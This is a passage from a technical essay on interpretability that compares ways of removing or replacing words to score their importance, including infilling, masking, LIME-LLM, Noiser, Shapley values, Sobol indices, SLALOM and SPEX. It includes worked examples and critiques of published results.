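which here is $0.3 \times (-0.80) = -0.24$. If the context made "denies" 99% certain, the effect would be only −0.008, even though the prediction still depends entirely on that word. Natural replacements therefore underrate words that the context predicts. This matters in hospital notes and legal documents, where much of the wording is formulaic.

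The score also depends on which model writes the replacements. An infilling model trained on hospital notes might restore "denies" 95% of the time, while a general one might restore it only 20% of the time. If "reports" were the only alternative, the effect would be −0.04 with the first model and −0.64 with the second.

An analyst can correct for this by counting how often the original word comes back and dividing the effect by $1-q$. This gives the average effect of the replacements that changed the word. When $q$ is close to 1, though, this average is based on very few samples. A hundred infills at $q = 0.99$ contain about one changed word, which may not be typical.

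### Explaining the model or the data

Arguably, −0.24 is the right answer, because "denies" adds little information if the rest of the note already suggests it. Researchers have had the same dispute over tabular data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two kinds of Shapley values. Interventional values follow the marginal convention for absent features, while observational values follow the conditional one, which takes the remaining features into account, as infilling does.

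In one example, the model is $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, the input is $(1, 1, 1)$, and every feature averages zero. The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3, the same as the coefficients. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of $\rho$, their observational values are $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$. At a correlation of 0.9, these are 2.45 and 2.55, which are nearly equal even though the coefficients are 2 and 3.

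Observational values can assign importance to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. They left body mass index out of the model, so its interventional importance was zero, but it still received observational importance because it correlates with features such as waist circumference.

The same thing can happen to words. Take the note "The patient denies any chest pain" and a classifier that ignores "any". The predicted risk is still 0.1 with "denies" and 0.9 with "reports". Suppose an infilling model restores "denies" 90% of the time when it can see "any", but only 50% of the time when it can't:

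| Visible words | Average risk |
|---|---|
| Neither "denies" nor "any" | 0.50 |
| Only "any" | 0.18 |
| Only "denies" | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.10 |

The Shapley value of "any" is $\tfrac12[(0.18-0.50)+(0.10-0.10)] = -0.16$, and that of "denies" is $\tfrac12[(0.10-0.50)+(0.10-0.18)] = -0.24$. So "any" gets 40% of the credit because it helps the infilling model guess the verb, even though it doesn't affect the prediction itself. Leave-one-out would correctly give "any" a score of zero, since "denies" stays in place when "any" is replaced.

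Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. For a bank customer who wants to know what to change, they recommend explaining the model. They trained a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster. For their linear model, this result was almost guaranteed, since a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in the log-odds from replacing that feature with its average.

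Their example for explaining the data is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model. Ranking the genes by observational values recovered more of the 40. A sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, so a researcher looking for candidates benefits from values that spread credit across the group.

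Sarpong and Commey cite Janzing and colleagues, who recommend interventional values for almost all purposes because conditional ones confuse association with causation, and Aas and colleagues, who prefer conditional values in risk management because interventional ones test the model on combinations that never occur. For text, Chen and colleagues' view that the choice depends on the purpose seems the most sensible. A patient who disputes a risk score needs to know what the classifier does with a different word, while a researcher studying which phrases in medical notes carry information about heart disease may prefer the conditional answer.

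### How models react to damaged text

The main argument for natural replacements is that unnatural ones produce out-of-distribution inputs, as shuffling correlated columns does in a table. In 2018, Shi Feng and colleagues showed that text models can react strangely to such inputs. They repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input, as long as the prediction stayed the same. In one example, a reading-comprehension model received a paragraph and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" They cut the question to the single word "did", and the model's confidence in its answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

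Saachi Jain and colleagues found a related problem in images in 2022. When they blacked out parts of photographs, a standard convolutional network's predictions shifted towards unrelated classes such as "crossword puzzle", because the black squares added a pattern that the network recognised rather than simply removing information. Vision transformers, which can leave out patches of an image, were much less affected.

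Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing tokens from text. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with ten random seeds each on SST-2, which contains film reviews, and SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and used the loss of accuracy as a proxy for how unfamiliar the inputs were.

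- Mask tokens and attention masking, which prevents the model from reading the removed positions, did the least damage.
- Deletion was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than attention masking for RoBERTa on SST-2.
- Replacing embeddings with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on SST-2.
- Averaging over replacements written by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

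Accuracy is a poor proxy for familiarity when the replacements are real words, so the last result is weak evidence against using natural text. If an infilling model turns "a wonderful film" into "a dreadful film", the classifier should change its answer, but the experiment counts the change as an error. The ranking is more informative for the other four methods, which remove words without adding new ones.

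Hase and colleagues also question the usual objection to out-of-distribution inputs, that nobody can tell whether the prediction changed because information disappeared or because the input looked strange. They argue that there is no ambiguity for one particular trained model, because the analyst replaced the features and the prediction changed. But people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. If the training data contained no masks, the response to a mask depends largely on the random starting weights and other training settings.

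If a classifier learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, masking the only word always produces the same input, a lone mask. Every importance score then depends on the model's prediction for that mask, which no training example directly influenced. Two classifiers that make the same predictions for every word in the dictionary could therefore give different importance scores for all of those words.

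Their argument builds on Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who point out in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that an explanation can describe a computation correctly and still mislead people about what it means. Neither paper shows how often this happens with current language models. These models were trained on a lot of fragmentary and misspelled text, so a missing word probably disrupts them less than it disrupted BERT. Their responses are still worth testing, because familiarity with broken sentences doesn't determine how a model interprets one.

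### Replacements written by a language model

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) replaces LIME's random deletions with fluent rewrites. For each list of words to keep and words to change, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes one new version of the text, in which it must copy the kept words exactly and fill the gaps. In half of the 20 versions, it chooses words that should preserve the classifier's prediction (neutral infill), and in the other half, words meant to change it (boundary infill). LIME's weighted linear regression then turns the classifier's outputs into importance scores.

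They tested the method on BERT classifiers with 150 short texts, 50 from each of three datasets, all of which the classifiers had labelled correctly. The measure was how well the scores picked out the words that people had marked as important:

| Method | SST-2 (sentiment) | HateXplain (hate speech) | CoLA (grammar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
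| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrases) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

These are ROC-AUC values, so random scoring would give 0.5. LIME-LLM has the best result on every dataset, but agreement with human markings is evidence that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model.

LIME's results also look wrong. Mihaila and colleagues attribute its 0.255 on CoLA to broken sentences providing no signal, but without any signal the score would be close to 0.5. A score this far below chance means LIME consistently ranked the marked words near the bottom. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, better than LIME-LLM on both. One possible cause is that LIME's software explains class 1 by default, which in CoLA means "acceptable", while all 50 CoLA test sentences were unacceptable.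 The large improvements over LIME are therefore weak evidence that fluent text solves the problem.

A second concern is that the rewriting model's instructions include a target label. In the chest pain example, neutral infill might replace "denies" with "lacks", leaving the risk at 0.1, while boundary infill would choose "reports". If only the verb changes, an equal mix gives an average risk of 0.5 and an effect of −0.40. Neutral infill alone would give an effect of 0, and boundary infill alone −0.80, so the score depends on the mix of instructions as well as the classifier. Boundary infill also concentrates on words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, which could bring the scores closer to human markings whatever the classifier does.

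The choice of rewriting model also affects the results. For the same HateXplain classifier, the ROC-AUC was 0.550 with GPT-4.1, 0.626 with Claude and 0.659 with Gemini 3 Flash. Safety filters can also prevent rewriting. LLiMe, an earlier method that paraphrases the whole text freely, failed on 86% of the HateXplain examples, probably because the model refused to paraphrase abuse.

ReAGent, which Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan introduced in 2024, applies a similar idea to text generation. It repeatedly replaces random groups of tokens in the prompt with predictions from RoBERTa and updates the tokens' scores based on how much the probability of the model's next token falls. RoBERTa receives no instruction to preserve or reverse an answer, which removes one source of bias. But its predictions will often restore the original word or a close substitute, so highly predictable words can still get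 scores that are too low.

### POMELO and the same problem in images

Images make it easier to measure how unnatural a replacement is. Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, explained a classifier that recognises hair colour in photographs of celebrities. They compared LIME's usual replacements with images from generative models, and measured how far the altered photographs lay from the training photographs in a neural network's internal representation:

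| Images | Distance score |
|---|---|
| Faces altered by a normalizing flow | 398 |
| Unaltered faces | 413 |
| Faces altered by a diffusion model | 415 |
| Regions repainted by a diffusion model | 418 |
| Regions filled with their average colour | 423 |
| Regions blurred | 496 |
| Regions filled with grey | 611 |
| Unrelated photographs (CIFAR-10) | 640 |
| Regions filled with black | 717 |
| Random noise | 1,388 |

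Faces with black patches were further from the training data than photographs of different things. The patches also pushed the classifier towards "black hair", which shows that a blank is not neutral if its colour is one of the possible answers. But filling each region with its average colour scored almost as well as the generative models and needed no extra training.

POMELO's two main samplers change the whole photograph at once. POMELO then measures how much each region changed and fits a linear model relating these amounts to the classifier's output. Its explanations overlapped better with hand-drawn outlines of the hair than LIME's did. Generating 1,000 images took about 5 seconds with the flow and 35 seconds with the diffusion model, compared with 2 seconds for simple replacements.

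Realistic changes preserve the correlations in the data, so POMELO cannot fully separate correlated features. Ademi and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every blond person has blue eyes. The generator would change hair and eyes together, and the explanation would highlight both, even if the classifier used only the hair. They consider this useful for finding spurious correlations and acknowledge that POMELO explains the model and its data together. This is the same dispute as the one between interventional and observational values, and better image generation doesn't resolve it.

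### Adding noise instead of removing words

A word doesn't have to disappear completely. Noiser, which Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, propose for explaining a model's next token, adds random noise to the embedding of one input token at a time:

1. For each token, a binary search finds the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's predicted next token unchanged.
2. The program takes the smallest of these amounts, which is the limit for the most sensitive token.
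3. It adds that same amount to each token in turn. The token's importance score is the resulting drop in the probability of the original prediction.

The program repeats this with ten random noise vectors. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested it on six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They measured faithfulness as the logarithm of each method's result divided by that of random scores, so zero means no better than random:

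| Method | Known facts | Word pairs with a distracting sentence | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.54 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |

Noiser had the highest average on all three tasks, including against the six other methods tested, which did not include ReAGent. These results should be read with caution because the faithfulness test blanks out parts of the token embeddings, which is closer to what Noiser does than to removing a word. The middle column may also contain an error, because the published results for the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma are identical to four decimal places for eight of the nine comparison methods.

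In another test, a second language model received the half of the words each method ranked highest and had to predict the original model's answer. It was correct for 51% of the prompts with occlusion, which hides one part of the input at a time, and for 45% with Noiser. This test mostly measures plausibility, since a different model makes the predictions, but it doesn't support the idea that noise is always better than removal.

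The results depended heavily on the rule for limiting the noise. On the known facts, Noiser's limit gave an average faithfulness of 1.81, and a fixed limit based on the typical length of the noise vector gave 1.72. Three other rules, such as taking the largest amount from the binary search instead of the smallest, gave 1.09 to 1.17, worse than a random amount (1.21). The length-based limit scored higher than Noiser's for both Gemma models.

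Limiting the noise doesn't guarantee a familiar input either. A noisy embedding usually corresponds to no word, and a model can keep its prediction even when the input is unlike anything in its training data. Noiser also needs access to the embeddings, which rules out closed models. Adding a little noise to the embedding of "denies" shows how sensitive the prediction is to that embedding, but not what the model would predict if the patient reported pain.

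### Training the model on missing text

All these methods choose a replacement that suits the model. The alternative is to include incomplete texts in the model's training. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example with the same label but 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. Test accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the removal methods almost disappeared.

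Importance scores computed on ordinary models looked better than they should have. On a set of yes-or-no questions, hiding the most influential words found by a random search lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 56 points, but lowered the confidence of a model trained on incomplete texts by only 32. Hase and colleagues attribute the gap to the ordinary model's reaction to strange inputs, which makes it easy to find words whose removal pushes its confidence to an extreme. The gap may also have arisen partly because the second model had learned to answer from fewer words.

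Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed this into masked fine-tuning. In every training batch, half of the texts stay complete, and each of the others has a randomly chosen share of its tokens masked, between 0% and 100%. They trained RoBERTa this way on 16 classification datasets. Accuracy on complete texts did not fall, but training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and some runs on artificial reasoning tasks failed to converge.

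When they masked every token, ordinary models did worse than always guessing the most common class. Models with masked fine-tuning did about as well as that guess, which is all one can expect from a text with no words. Madsen and colleagues also compared the models' internal embeddings for masked test texts with those for masked validation texts. Only with masked fine-tuning did the test texts consistently look familiar. (A statistical test like this can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that an input is familiar.)

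One test of faithfulness masked the highest-ranked tokens first and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from masking random tokens. On SST-2, the area between the two accuracy curves was 52% for leave-one-out and 32% for Integrated Gradients, where larger is better. On one of the artificial reasoning tasks, both methods reached 40%. Leave-one-out has an advantage in this test because it uses the same masks.

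These results don't show that masked fine-tuning makes importance scores more faithful, a limitation Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. Showing this would require the same measurement on ordinary models, which they left out because masks are out of distribution for those models, making the measurement invalid.

### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, includes masking from the start of pretraining. It is a diffusion language model: during training, the program masks random tokens, and the model learns to restore them. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that the mask thereby becomes a learned representation of "no information at this position". They require a faithful explanation to meet two conditions:

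- **Agreement.** The importance scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input. If the scores imply a change of $\hat\Delta$ in the logit and the real change is $\Delta$, then $|\Delta - \hat\Delta|$ must be no larger than a stated tolerance.
- **Validity.** The changes must be of a kind that the model encountered in training.

These conditions are a useful checklist for any perturbation method. With an ordinary classifier, leave-one-out scores can satisfy agreement without validity, because they perfectly predict the effect of deleting one word even if the resulting sentence is unlike anything in the training data. Valid replacements don't guarantee agreement either. If two sentences both give the applicant's salary, their separate scores will not predict the effect of removing both.

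The paper defines a token's importance as the change in the logit when a mask replaces it, but Steerling-8B instead uses Integrated Gradients along a straight line from the mask's embedding to the token's. The model was trained on the two ends of this path, the mask and the token, but not on the mixtures in between, although Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe it as a path through states that the model was trained on. Those mixtures could be out of distribution, and the gradients along the path need not match the effect of masking the token.

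The scores for input words would be easy to check by masking tokens one at a time and comparing the resulting changes in the model's output with the scores. The paper's four interpretability metrics do not do this, because they all concern concepts. Steerling-8B has an extra component that expresses each logit as a sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. These contributions add up exactly to the logit by design, but that does not show whether the scores for input words are accurate.

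The concept component accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and training it required concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of text. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Adding the concept component had only a small effect on how performance grows with computation. But that comparison kept the rest of the model the same, so it doesn't show the effect of switching from ordinary next-token training to masking.

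### Does a familiar mask settle what absence means?

Training with masks makes the response to a mask something the model has learned, which answers Hase and colleagues' objection. What the model learns, however, is to make the best prediction from the remaining words. For a classifier that sees randomly masked texts with their original labels, the ideal output is

$$p(y \mid \text{visible words}) = \sum_w p(w \mid \text{visible words})\; p(y \mid \text{visible words}, w),$$

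where $w$ is the hidden word. This is the same average that infilling calculates. If "denies" fills the gap in 70% of comparable notes, a perfectly trained classifier will respond to "The patient (mask) chest pain" with a risk of 0.34, and the effect of "denies" will again be −0.24.

Training with a mask teaches the model to treat it consistently, as a signal to use the context to guess what was removed. A trained mask is therefore a form of infilling that needs one model call instead of many samples. It also avoids the mismatch between the infilling model's data and the classifier's. But it underrates predictable words in the same way as other infilling, and it can't provide the −0.80 that a patient disputing the prediction would want to know.

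Even that meaning depends on how the masks were placed in training. Masks can reveal the label unless they were placed at random. Jacovi and Goldberg studied systems in which one component selects words and another makes a prediction from them. They trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. For IMDB film reviews, it matched one system's decisions 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Similarly, if officials black out more text in serious cases, a model trained on the redacted documents may learn to treat a redaction as a sign that the case is serious.

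### Choosing a replacement

When the question is about a specific alternative, replacing the original text with a chosen substitute is the clearest option. An analyst can report that the predicted risk is 0.1 with "denies" and 0.9 with "reports" without defining what it means for a word to be absent, and readers can judge whether the comparison is fair. The analyst should choose the substitutes before seeing the predictions, since it is easy to find one afterwards that changes the prediction dramatically. This works for words and short phrases, but changing a property such as politeness usually means rewriting the whole text, which introduces other problems.

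If there is no obvious alternative, deleting a whole sentence is often better than deleting a word. A letter with one sentence missing usually still reads like an ordinary letter, unless a later sentence refers to the missing one. For single words, a mask token is a good choice if the model was trained with one. Madsen and colleagues suggest that for instruction-following models, it may be enough to say in the prompt that some content has been redacted and to mark the gaps. The prompt with the complete text should include the same instruction, so that the measured effect comes only from the redaction.

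Whatever the method, it makes sense to repeat the analysis of the highest-ranked units with a second kind of replacement. For ten words this takes only ten more calls, or eleven if the prompt with the complete text also has to change. If one of the two replacements is infilling, the analyst should report how often it restored the original word. A low score is much weaker evidence that a word is unimportant when the restoration rate is 95% than when it is 5%.

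## Turning measured changes into importance scores

After running the model on the altered texts, the analyst has to turn the recorded outputs into importance scores. Different methods can give very different scores for the same outputs. Suppose a classifier gives a film review containing the phrase "not bad" a sentiment score, where higher means more favourable. The analyst removes each word alone and then both, which gives these hypothetical scores:

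| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only "not" | −0.5 |
| Only "bad" | −2 |
| Both | 1 |

### Four ways to score "not bad"

Leave-one-out compares the full phrase with the phrase after one deletion. The score for "not" is $1 - (-2) = 3$, and the score for "bad" is $1 - (-0.5) = 1.5$. Both scores correctly measure the effect of a single deletion, since deleting "bad" does make this review look less favourable. But they don't show that "bad" is strongly negative without "not". They also add up to 4.5, although deleting both words lowers the model's output by only 1.

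The Shapley value averages each word's effect over the two orders in which the words can enter:

$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac12\big[(-0.5 - 0) + (1 - (-2))\big] = 1.25, \qquad \phi_{\text{bad}} = \tfrac12\big[(-2 - 0) + (1 - (-0.5))\big] = -0.25$$

These add up to 1, as they should. The word "bad" has two large effects with opposite signs, −2 and +1.5, which average to −0.25 and make it look almost irrelevant.

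A linear fit that gives the four texts equal weight produces the same coefficients:

$$g = -0.875 + 1.25\,z_{\text{not}} - 0.25\,z_{\text{bad}}$$

where $z$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The fit is wrong by 0.875 on every one of the four texts. For the full phrase, for example, it predicts 0.125 instead of 1. The squared errors add up to 3.06, and the squared deviations of the scores from their mean add up to 4.69, so the fit explains $1 - 3.06/4.69 = 35\%$ of the variance. Someone who sees only the coefficients can't tell that the fit is so poor.

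LIME gives more weight to texts that are closer to the original. If each deletion halves a text's weight, the coefficients become 1.83 and 0.33, so "bad" now appears to make the review more favourable. As the weight of the text with neither word approaches zero, the coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores of 3 and 1.5. The sign of the coefficient for "bad" therefore depends on LIME's distance setting.

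Sobol indices divide up the variance of the score when each word is present half of the time. The average effects of "not" and "bad" contribute $(1.25/2)^2 = 0.391$ and $(0.25/2)^2 = 0.016$. The interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, $1 - (-0.5) - (-2) = 3.5$, and contributes $(3.5/4)^2 = 0.766$. The total variance is 1.172, of which "not" accounts for 33%, "bad" for 1% and the interaction for 65%. The first-order index of 1% for "bad" would be misleading on its own, because the word's total index, which includes the interaction, is 67%. None of the indices shows whether a word raises or lowers the score.

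| Method | "not" | "bad" | What the numbers hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 1.5 | "Bad" is negative without "not" |
| Shapley value | 1.25 | −0.25 | The effect of "bad" changes sign |
| Equally weighted linear fit | 1.25 | −0.25 | The fit misses 65% of the variance |
| First-order Sobol index | 33% | 1% | The direction of the effects, and the interaction |

Such disagreement is common. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

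The interaction share also depends on how much text the analyst removes. If each word is present 90% of the time instead of 50%, the shares become 74% for "not", 14% for "bad" and 12% for the interaction. A linear fit would then explain 88% of the variance for the same model and phrase. So a claim about how much interactions matter is hard to interpret without the deletion rate.

Sobol indices assume independent features, so they are easier to justify for text than for tables, because an analyst can switch words on and off independently. They are one of four perturbation methods for classifiers and text generators in *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a free library for Hugging Face language models. By default, the library uses words as the features and explains the logit. Sobol indices require many model runs, however. Using 30 sentences as the features and 1,000 samples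 takes 32,000 runs.

### A fact stated twice

Suppose the letter that gives the applicant's salary in two sentences gets an approval score of 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives each sentence an importance of 0, while the Shapley value gives each $\tfrac12[(1-0) + (1-1)] = \tfrac12$.

Now suppose instead that one sentence gives the salary and another the rent, and that the model approves the loan only when both are present:

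| | Either sentence is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, each sentence | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, each sentence | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First-order Sobol index, each sentence | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sobol share of the interaction | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

Shapley values and Sobol indices give the same scores in these two situations, even though deleting one sentence does nothing in the first and reverses the decision in the second. Leave-one-out distinguishes them, but it gives the repeated salary the same score as an irrelevant sentence. The interaction between the sentences is negative when they duplicate each other and positive when each matters only if the other is present.

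Shapley values also shrink when a fact is repeated more often. If three sentences give the salary, each gets 1/3, and if ten do, each gets 1/10. An equally weighted linear fit shrinks them faster, because each coefficient is the probability that all the other copies are absent, which is 1/4 for three sentences and 1/512 for ten. (The two methods give the same scores when features interact only in pairs.) A decisive fact can therefore rank below a minor one that appears only once. The simplest solution is to treat all statements of the same fact as one feature.

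In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) criticise ContextCite's sparse linear fit as sensitive to redundancy. This shrinkage is one reason to agree, but their benchmark supports the criticism only weakly because it combines a relevant passage with an irrelevant story rather than repeating a fact. They also report average scores of 4.25 to 5.10 for their method, although their definition caps the score at 1.

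### Why transformers don't learn additive functions

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem extends beyond a few awkward phrases. An additive function gives each token a weight, which may depend on its position, and sums the weights. The paper proves that a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, can't represent such a function except in trivial cases.

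The proof relies on the attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens by taking a weighted average whose weights add up to 1. If the input changes from "perfect" to "perfect perfect" and then "perfect perfect perfect", the output stays the same, because the average of identical vectors doesn't depend on how many there are. Adding layers doesn't help, because each layer again receives identical vectors. But an additive function that adds 1.5 for each "perfect" must return 1.5, 3 and 4.5. The only additive functions this architecture can represent are those that are constant or depend only on the first token.

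The proof assumes that the model receives no information about token positions, whereas real models do. Leemann and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, because the network would have to undo the averaging for an enormous number of possible texts. The proof also requires the function to be additive across texts of different lengths. If every text has 20 tokens and attention gives them equal weight, the output can be the sum of the token values divided by 20, which is additive. The proof therefore has little bearing on explanations that replace words with mask tokens, since these keep the length constant.

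Leemann and colleagues tested the claim on real models with position information. They generated texts averaging 15 words from a vocabulary of ten. Each word had a fixed weight between −1.5 and 1.5, and the sum of the weights determined the log-odds of a positive label. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on these texts and tested them on repetitions of "perfect". The three models' outputs stayed almost constant as the number of repetitions grew, while simple fully connected networks reproduced the expected rise fairly well. SHAP values for "perfect" in BERT and GPT-2 were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

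This is good evidence that the models don't extend an additive rule to new inputs, but weaker evidence about how they treat ordinary ones. The training texts mixed ten words at random, so a text containing only "perfect" would almost never have appeared among them. The test inputs were out of distribution, like the empty corners in Hooker and Mentch's simulations.

### SLALOM

As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model), which gives each token two numbers. The value $v$ is the log-odds the token would produce on its own, and the importance $s$ determines how much it counts alongside other tokens:

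$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

The output is a weighted average of the values, so repeating "perfect" doesn't change it. SLALOM also handles the repeated salary well. If both salary sentences have a value of 1 and much more importance than the rest of the letter, the output is close to 1 whether the letter contains one of them or both.

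However, SLALOM can't handle "not bad". Each word lowers the score when it appears without the other, so both need negative values, and no weighted average of negative values can produce the phrase's score of +1. SLALOM can represent one token reducing another's influence, but not one word reversing another's meaning. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

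In their experiments, one version of SLALOM predicted how a classifier's output would change after the removal of up to ten random tokens. Its squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next-best method. But when they tested only whether the top-ranked words were the influential ones, SLALOM's advantage over SHAP disappeared (lower is better):

| Model | SLALOM | SHAP | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
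|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.557 |
| DistilBERT | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.495 |
| GPT-2 | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.230 | 0.454 |
| Average | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.094 | 0.502 |

### An additive summary of a non-additive model

The proof does not support choosing gradient-based methods over LIME and SHAP for transformers. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, recommends this choice because LIME and SHAP assume additivity. But gradient-based methods also give each token a single number, and Integrated Gradients, which the notes recommend, did far worse than SHAP in the experiments accompanying the proof.

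Shapley values only divide a total among the features, so they don't require an additive model. Using them to predict how the score will change when a word is deleted is a mistake. In "not bad", for example, the Shapley value of "not" is 1.25, but deleting "not" lowers the score by 3.

An additive summary can also be enough to find the main components a model needs for a task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads, small components inside a model, that Llama-3.1-8B needs for mathematics. A method that ignored interactions did about as well with 300 model evaluations as ProxySPEX, which looks for interactions, did with 500. ProxySPEX's developers used 5,000 evaluations in similar experiments, so the comparison doesn't show that interactions are unimportant.

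### SPEX

A long text has too many possible interactions to measure them all. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) assume that only a few are large and that these each involve only a few features. There is some support for this. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to closely reproduce a model's outputs on masked inputs. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) found a similar concentration in models such as Qwen3-8B and Phi-4.

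SPEX describes the model's output as a sum of Fourier coefficients, one for each set of features $T$:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

where $S$ is the set of features present. For "not bad", the coefficients are −0.375 for the empty set (the average score), −0.625 for "not", 0.125 for "bad" and 0.875 for the pair. The squares of the last three are exactly the variances in the Sobol calculation. Looking for large Fourier coefficients is therefore the same as looking for large pieces of the variance.

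The search works as follows:

1. SPEX runs the model on a structured group of 256 masked texts. With so few texts, many coefficients merge into each of 256 sums. Since large coefficients are rare, most of the sums contain at most one.
2. It repeats the group with certain features switched from present to absent or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched features, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the set. An error-correcting code, of the kind engineers use to send messages over noisy channels, determines which features to switch, so that the search tolerates some noise.
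3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found and searches the remainder again.

SPEX does this with three groups of texts. At the main setting, it takes 21,504 model calls for 12 to 36 features and 43,008 for about 1,000 to 2,000. The number of calls grows slowly with the length of the text but is high even for short texts. At two seconds per call, a prompt with 30 sentences would take about 12 hours. With up to 14 features, running every subset takes fewer calls than SPEX.

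Kang and colleagues measured accuracy as $R^2$, the share of variance explained, on 10,000 random masks per text. They used film reviews and two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA:

| Texts | SPEX | Equally weighted linear fit | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
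| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

A linear fit explains most of the variance in the reviews but often less than half in the question-answering tasks, where the model has to combine facts. SHAP's negative values mean its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Kang and colleagues point out that this is unsurprising, because Shapley values are meant to add up to the total rather than to predict the output for random masks.

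Much of SPEX's advantage comes from modeling interactions between pairs of features. For texts with 32 to 63 features, a fit that included all pairs scored 0.90 on reviews, 0.53 on DROP and 0.59 on HotpotQA, where SPEX scored 0.57. The test masks also remove about half of each text, so interactions look more important than they would be after small edits, as the "not bad" example showed.

In a case study, GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues interpret this interaction as a sign that the model was relying on the familiar version of the puzzle. This is plausible, but rewording the puzzle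 to avoid these words would test it more directly.

### ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of calls by using another regularity. When a set of features has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. They measured this on 20 examples each from a film review classifier and an image captioning task. When they removed one feature from a set with a large coefficient, on average more than 80% of the resulting subsets also had large coefficients.

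ProxySPEX uses boosted decision trees because they are good at learning this kind of structure. It runs the language model on random masks, trains the trees to predict the model's outputs, and calculates the Fourier coefficients directly from the trees, without further model calls. Keeping about 200 coefficients preserved nearly all of the accuracy.

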